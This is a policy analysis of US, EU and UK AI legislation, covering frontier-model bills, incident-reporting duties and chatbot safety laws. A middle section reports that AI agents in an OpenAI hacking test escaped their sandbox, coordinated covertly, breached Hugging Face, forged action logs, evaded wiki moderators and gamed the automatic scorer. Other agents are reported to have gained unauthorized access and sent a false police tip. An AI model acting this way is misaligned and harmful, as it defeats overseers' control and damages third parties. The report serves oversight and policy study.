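A Senate bill would give the government a more direct role in testing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release. Developers that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would have access to the model itself, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves most of the inspection to private firms. This would avoid relying on verifiers who depend on the companies that hire them, but the department would need enough specialists to avoid delaying every release.

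Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a wider bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum groups it with attempts to create a national framework for AI as a whole. Neither Senate proposal has become law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

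Amodei's outline overlaps with the FRONTIER Act on assessment and outside checks, but the bill has no equivalent of its waiting period. The bill's emergency orders could stop a training run only if a catastrophic risk was present or impending, whereas the outline would allow time for evaluation even when nobody had yet found a danger.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December. He meant that established companies were trying to shape the rules to suit themselves. The criticism partly applies to compulsory testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would most affect companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

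### The argument over preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft was much narrower and would have preempted state laws for only three years. Even so, Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption.

Supporters of preemption argue that developers build a model in one state and sell it in all of them. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *US Federal*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Biometric Update reports that the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, but would still let states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. According to Khan, OpenAI has proposed what it calls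 "reverse federalism", in which Congress writes recent and pending state laws into a federal framework.

The Office of Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. This is a weak argument so far for frontier developers, because the three state laws are so alike. A better argument is that a federal law can do things the states can't do well, such as paying for a national testing centre, using classified intelligence about a threat or restricting a model nationwide. Congress could do all of this without overriding the state laws.

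How much state law would be preempted depends on the version of the draft. The June draft would have preempted any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, among the laws the draft would displace, and the draft would have put nothing in its place for smaller developers. It would not have preempted laws on how companies deploy and use AI. But the Future of Privacy Forum warns that a chatbot law requiring changes to a model's training could count as either type.

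The July bill instead names three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that the bill is aimed at the three state laws on frontier developers. The training-data law would probably survive, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive too, at least where it rests on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

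Under this narrower approach, a state could no longer ask a developer for an incident report, but it could apparently still limit how much computing power the developer used, as California's proposed SB 27 would. Industry would find such a limit much more burdensome than reporting. A court might read the bill more broadly to avoid this odd result.

The bill could also leave a gap in time between state and federal rules. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks. The bill doesn't delay preemption, so the states' rules could lapse months before the federal ones replaced them. A developer might argue that it didn't have to report incidents to anyone in the meantime. The ban covers "new substantive obligations", so a state could reply that its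 existing law isn't new, but the official summary suggests that the sponsors intend to displace existing laws too.

Another gap would arise because the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, while preemption would protect developers of any size. A company that built a dangerous model with less computation would have no federal duty to report incidents, and states could not impose one.

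The sponsors answer that states would help enforce the national rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for fines, so enforcement wouldn't depend on the federal government alone. Trahan's office makes this argument for the June draft, and the July bill keeps the arrangement. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended. A federal government that wanted to be lenient with a company could bring a weak case and delay a stronger state one.

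Reactions to the July version were nevertheless warmer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, which had opposed passing the June draft as written, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The quotation appears in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a press release that collects praise for the bill, so it isn't a fair sample of opinion. Even in that release, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked the sponsors to ensure that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. Delaying preemption until then would avoid a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones, without weakening the national standard.

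### Where the bills stand

The Great American AI Act never went beyond a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act has taken over its frontier provisions. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As of September, that legislative record listed no later step. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

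On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the July provisions on audits, incidents and preemption may differ from the version Congress eventually considers.

The White House could be an obstacle even if the House agrees. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. Bullock calls passage "a pretty heavy lift". Time is also short, because any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

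## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the reporting laws

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents and California's SB 53 were in force in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it. California officials later said their law had not required a report, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's did.

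### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave agents a set of exercises called ExploitGym, switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the hacking.

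Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents that couldn't solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for downloading software. On 8 July they used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. There they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that run the live site. They ran code on 41 of its production "workers", which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

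METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the investigation with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most had no part in the attack.

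METR concludes that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many news reports instead describe the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the exercises.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
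|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents exchange messages and go online without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the message board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the software service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
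| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own test | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public |

After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and told the service's developer, JFrog, about the flaw. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents escaped again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

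Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account to 17,613 actions by the agents. When Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own network prompted the investigation that revealed the connection to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face.

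The European Commission seems to have known about the breach slightly before the public. Its officials said in late July that OpenAI had briefed them ahead of the 21 July announcement, which would put the briefing on 20 or 21 July. It is less clear when California found out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a company spokesperson who told Bloomberg that OpenAI had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but did not name them. State officials may have learned of the breach from the announcement.

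### Two months on a German wiki

In late August, outside researchers found traces of another escape. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they had been searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used its pages to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

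The programmer Simon Willison summarises the researchers' timeline. Agents began posting lists of links on the wiki on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned up the spam on 2 June. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. When agents detected that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

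OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, three months after the moderator had first cleaned up the pages. It promised to publish a framework for disclosing such events within weeks. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in the report on that breach. Volunteers later found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

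### California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The text of the law largely explains this answer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody had been hurt and no catastrophe had occurred, so only the fourth kind could apply, which is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

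In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings in August strengthened the case for deception. Agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained forged entries, all on a small scale. The agents were targeting the automatic scorer, so a lawyer could still argue that they weren't trying to escape OpenAI's monitoring.

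KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and its wording supports them. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skills. It better fits a test Anthropic ran in April, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system.

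Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. I don't find this argument conclusive.

SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and 700 agents had just carried out such an attack over several days. Cal OES's reading and the opposite reading are both defensible.

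The timing makes the judgement harder. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, three weeks before METR published its evidence of forged records. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a report depend on the very facts that reports are meant to reveal, and that often only an investigation can establish.

The New York and Illinois laws would not have done better. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that both states shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California, a definition that no escape so far has clearly met. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

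The summaries of internal risk that large developers send to Cal OES might have included a warning, but they are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI's summary mentioned the message board. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The EU's definition and its research exemption

In the EU, the first question is whether the breach was a "serious incident". Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in Lawfare that it was reportable, but that similar events in future may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that this breach qualified, since it arguably caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

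Harm to property is the category most likely to apply. The agents gained administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied its private code. A court could reasonably treat that as serious harm, even though the company stayed in business and lost no equipment.

The second difficulty is that the breach happened during a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, notes that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that the reporting duty in Article 55 also depends on market access. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reaches a similar result from the Act's definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and its definition of a provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means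 making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a company has no duty to report what an unreleased model does, however dangerous the model is.

There are two good replies in the Hugging Face case. The Act's explanatory text refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use", which would make little sense if incidents during development never counted. GPT-5.6 Sol was also already on the market, so OpenAI was a provider of at least one of the models involved. OpenAI could answer that it was testing Sol in a configuration it did not sell, but that is a weaker defence than never having released the model.

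If the research model had been the only model involved, only the first reply would still apply. A company could then have two nearly identical breaches in the same month and have to report only the one that also involved a released model. That would be odd for a law about systemic risk, because companies often keep their most capable models in-house for months before anyone else can use them.

California's SB 53 can apply to incidents with unreleased models, which the AI Act may not cover. But SB 53 covers few kinds of harm, fewer than the AI Act does.

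OpenAI's filings don't settle the matter. It sent the Commission an incident report about the German wiki, where nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm, but no formal report about the RubyGems incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not give the date of the wiki report. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The Code of Practice doesn't help much either, because its deadlines don't cover this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

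Any proceedings that follow the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic could give the first official answer on the research exemption.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that a recent Anthropic model had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. These cases raise the same legal questions as the Hugging Face breach.

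In two other incidents that Anthropic disclosed, agents submitted public forms rather than breaking into systems. One filed visa forms on a live government site, and the other sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for about two months. Anyone can fill in a public form, so security tools that look for break-ins may not detect an agent doing it.

Neither incident fits California's definition unless somebody was hurt. If officers had acted on the false tip and injured an innocent person, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control of a model that caused bodily injury. No report would be due if the officers had ignored the tip, even though the agent would have done the same thing. The EU's definition also depends largely on consequences, though it includes indirect ones.

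### Slow detection and slow reporting

Legal deadlines start only once a company knows of an incident, so they don't limit how long detection may take. No one detected the false tip to the Philadelphia police for two months, and a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that time.

In the Hugging Face incident, too, most of the delay was in detection. OpenAI identified its own role nine days after the agents first entered the live systems. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

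Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the government. It then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A legal deadline could have helped, especially one like the Code's, which lets a company file an incomplete first report and fill in the gaps later. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

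The German wiki incident involved problems with both detection and reporting. An article in The Next Web treats it as a failure of detection, because outsiders found the activity and made it public. But the article also says Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the activity weeks before the company said anything, so at least part of the delay was in reporting.

### What the companies volunteered

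Even if SB 53 had applied to the Hugging Face breach, a report of a few lines would have satisfied it. The fuller analysis promised under the EU's Code goes to the AI Office, not the public. No law required OpenAI to publish a technical account or to let researchers from METR and Redwood spend six days on its premises with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

The two reports answered several of the questions that Arnold and Llerena asked in July, including how OpenAI detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. They showed that hundreds of agents divided up work, and that some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. OpenAI also disclosed the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which a company's lawyers would normally prefer to keep private.

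The warnings before the attack were near misses, which neither California nor the EU separately requires companies to report. A law requiring such reports would also have needed a short deadline for officials to hear in time. A 15-day deadline counted from the alert on 27 June would have ended on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's live systems, while a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 30 June. Officials might still have done nothing with the report, since OpenAI's own staff saw the same evidence and didn't stop the test.

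OpenAI also limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May, and excluded its own response and planned repairs from their review. It could also redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report notes otherwise. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised the investigation but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

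METR's staff say they also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies also have a reason to hold back as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, because a developer that shares information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

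## Protecting chatbot users in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

California's SB 53 would not normally require a developer to report one chatbot user's suicide, because it covers a single death only in narrow circumstances, such as when the developer loses control of its model. Suicides by chatbot users have led to separate laws on chatbots' conversations with users. Most of these laws apply to the company that runs the chatbot, which may not have built the model.

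### Deaths after long conversations

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. His mother sued the company that October, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. According to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility. Other families have since sued, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) notes that California courts are coordinating the mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single proceeding.

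Some of the people who died were adults. Sophie Rottenberg, the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), was 29. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend.

Lawsuits can't show how common such conversations are. The best figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of weekly users whose messages contain signs of crisis. The head counts below multiply those shares by the 800 million weekly users OpenAI announced the same month.

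| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. ChatGPT has grown since then, and by September 2026 OpenAI claimed it had more than a billion weekly users. At the same rate, at least 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week, but the rate may have changed along with the model and its users.

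The percentages are also uncertain because the conversations are so rare. Suppose a detector examines a million users, of whom 1,500 are in crisis. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so about seven in eight alerts will be false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

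OpenAI's figures also don't measure how much harm ChatGPT causes, because they don't compare its users with similar people who didn't use it. Many of the users in distress would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found help through the chatbot.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots". It defines these as chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, a company can't avoid the law by marketing its product as something else. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical help or productivity. It also exempts some voice-activated speakers, and video-game characters that can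 discuss only the game.

ChatGPT probably qualifies, because it can remember earlier conversations and talk about a user's loneliness, and the exemption for productivity tools applies only to a bot with no other use. A company could still argue that its assistant answers personal questions without sustaining a relationship.

The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to people in California. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must at least include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish its details on its website.

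These rules protect adults as well as children. But they set no standard for how reliably the chatbot must recognise a crisis, and they don't require the operator to end the conversation or alert anyone. SB 243 would have allowed a chatbot to show Rottenberg a hotline number every evening while nobody else learned of her distress.

Three further duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor:

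- It must disclose that the user is talking to AI, even if this is obvious.
- In a continuing conversation, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

A teenager who chats for two hours every night may never see the three-hour reminder. The rule on sexual content also appears not to cover written role-play that never tells the child to do anything.

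From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols, without personal information about users. The office will publish data from the reports. Referral counts are hard to interpret, because a company that made fewer referrals than a rival of the same size might have fewer users in crisis, or its chatbot might have missed most of them. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't require them to estimate how many cases they missed.

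Anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator broke the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. SB 53, by contrast, leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The right to sue gives families a direct claim, but they would have to connect the injury to the violation. That could be difficult if the company had displayed the hotline number and the user had ignored it.

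### New York and the state laws of 2026

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's. Like California's, it requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. But New York requires operators to remind adults as well as minors that the companion is not human. They must do so at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours as the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

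New York's definition of a companion is narrower than California's. It covers only systems that remember past interactions, ask emotional questions without prompting and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant that waits for the user to bring up their feelings might not qualify, even though it could then have the same conversation.

Washington and Oregon passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington shortens the interval between reminders to an hour for minors and bans certain manipulative techniques for keeping them engaged. The ban addresses the problem in the lawsuits more directly than a notice does, because it restricts how the chatbot behaves. Oregon lets injured users sue for $1,000 per violation, as California does.

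More state laws may follow. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August. Technology companies are helping to draft some of them and, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Such exemptions matter because children may discuss personal problems with a chatbot whatever its legal category. For example, a pupil may open a homework assistant to ask about algebra and end up telling it about being bullied.

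### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules than most states have, particularly on age checks and parental control.

| Bill | Main rules | Committee progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors; age checks for all chatbot users; criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offence | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026 |
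| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts; parental consent for teenagers; most protective settings by default | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026 |
| CHAT Act | Age checks and parental consent for companion chatbots; alerts to parents about suicidal thoughts | Introduced in 2025 |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Disclosure to minors; crisis resources; advice to take a break after three hours | Introduced in 2025 |

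The GUARD Act is the most severe of these measures. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, describes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. According to K-12 Dive, the bill would require companies to check the age of every user, including adults who only want help with routine tasks such as spreadsheets.

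The CHATBOT Act relies more on parents. Under the version described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, parents would oversee their children's chatbot use through family accounts. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from sharing obscene content with minors or materially assisting suicide. According to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, it approved the bill by voice vote, together with a bill on young people's privacy when they use AI, another on AI toys, and the Kids Online Safety Act.

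On 29 June the House passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reported that the committee version included rules for chatbots, along with preemption language that Democrats opposed. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, gave the final vote as 267 to 117. The House left out a "duty of care", a general obligation to guard against harm to young users. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act contains one, and senators regard it as essential.

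The two chambers had not settled this by mid-November. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that some senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence policy bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills will lapse on 3 January unless they become law first.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, already has the power to ask companies how their chatbots affect children. On 11 September 2025 it sent compulsory information orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, make money from engagement and inform parents of the risks.

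The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they were not accusations, and the answers go to the agency instead of the public. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. But the FTC can require a company to hand over internal test results, which California's annual reporting rule does not.

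### The European Union: disclosure, manipulation and platform law

The EU has no law specifically on companion chatbots, but two parts of the AI Act apply to them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. As in California, no notice is needed where this would be obvious to a reasonable person. ChatGPT may not need a notice, since most people who use it know it is AI. A cloned voice on a customer helpline clearly would need one. The maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

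Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

Regulators would have a strong case if a companion app told a lonely user that its character would die unless the user paid for a subscription, and the user ran up serious debts. The ban would be harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions because people rated agreeable answers highly during its training. The effect may be just as harmful, and the Act covers effects as well as aims, but the company could argue that it never deliberately used a manipulative technique.

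The Digital Services Act (DSA) fits chatbots less well because it mainly governs services that carry, store or search for other people's content, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. OpenAI already accepts that the DSA applies to some of its services, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists the transparency reports it has published under the law.

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. A designated service must assess and reduce its risks to minors and to mental health, undergo an annual independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

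How much this would help depends on what the Commission designates. If a designation covered only ChatGPT's web searches, it might not cover a long conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT never searched the web. The Commission has more scope to act when a chatbot is part of a platform it has already designated. In January 2026, for example, it opened an investigation into the social network X over the risks of its built-in chatbot, Grok.

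### The gap in the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

British law has a similar problem, because Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 mainly with social media and search engines in mind. The regulator, Ofcom, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another, create characters for other people to talk to, or use it to search several websites. The Act also covers chatbots that generate pornography, and requires their providers to use effective age checks to keep children out.

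The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks privately to one person, doesn't search the web and doesn't produce pornography. Many of the conversations most likely to cause concern are with chatbots of this kind. In early 2026, Ofcom investigated the spread of sexualised images on X but said that, because of this limit, it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app.

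In February 2026 the government, then led by Keir Starmer, promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. It planned to do this through the Crime and Policing Bill, and sought a power to extend the Act through regulations, which are quicker to pass than a new statute. In the spring it also consulted the public on limiting children's access to chatbots.

Duties on illegal content would help most with material such as sexual images of children, and less with suicide. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England, but the offence requires intent, and under the Online Safety Act that intent must be that of the person who controls the bot. Nobody is likely to show that a large AI company intended its chatbot to encourage suicide. A rule like California's would avoid this difficulty because it requires a working protocol whatever the company intended.

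### Who has to act when two companies are involved

OpenAI builds its models and runs ChatGPT, so it owes both sets of duties. The position differs when a start-up runs a companion app on a model it rents from OpenAI.

| Law | Start-up that runs the app | OpenAI, as developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 and New York's companion law | Notices and suicide protocol; in California, annual reports as well | No direct duty |
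| AI Act, Article 50 | Must design the app to disclose that it is AI | No direct duty |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Must not manipulate users in banned ways | Not the provider of the finished app |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | None, unless it becomes a model provider itself | Documentation; serious incident reports if the model carries systemic risk |
| DSA and Online Safety Act | Duties if the service falls within their scope | No direct duty for the start-up's service |

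This division places most of the duties on the company that can see the conversations. The start-up can add a hotline notice or a time limit, but it may be unable to change how the underlying model responds to a desperate person. OpenAI can change that by retraining the model, but it may not know how old the app's users are. SB 243 gives the start-up a reason to choose a safer model and demand evidence from its supplier, though a small customer has little power to make the supplier provide it.

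The developer's duty under the AI Act partly fills this gap. If a model with systemic risk led indirectly to a user's suicide in the EU, the developer might have to report the death to the AI Office, within ten days if it has signed the Code of Practice. SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions do not require companies to report individual deaths to any regulator. There is a separate dispute, most advanced in Canada, over whether companies should tell the police about users who seem dangerous. China has written its own rules for human-like chatbots.

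### Age checks

SB 243 applies its extra duties for minors only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, so companies don't have to check users' ages. This protects adults' privacy, since they don't have to upload a passport, but it also gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors.

OpenAI has gone further than SB 243 requires by estimating users' ages from information such as when they are active, what they discuss and how long they have had their account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users into its teenage mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

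The method performed badly in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Accounts registered to adults never switched to teenage mode over many days, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Under SB 243, a court could decide that an operator knew a user was a child if the user told the chatbot their age and it replied accordingly.

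Checking identity documents would identify more of these children but have greater drawbacks. A company would hold proof of identity alongside conversations about illness, sexuality or abuse, and a thief could steal both. Some adults would stop asking sensitive questions, and adults without documents could lose access. Requiring parental consent would also make it harder for a teenager to seek help about a violent parent.

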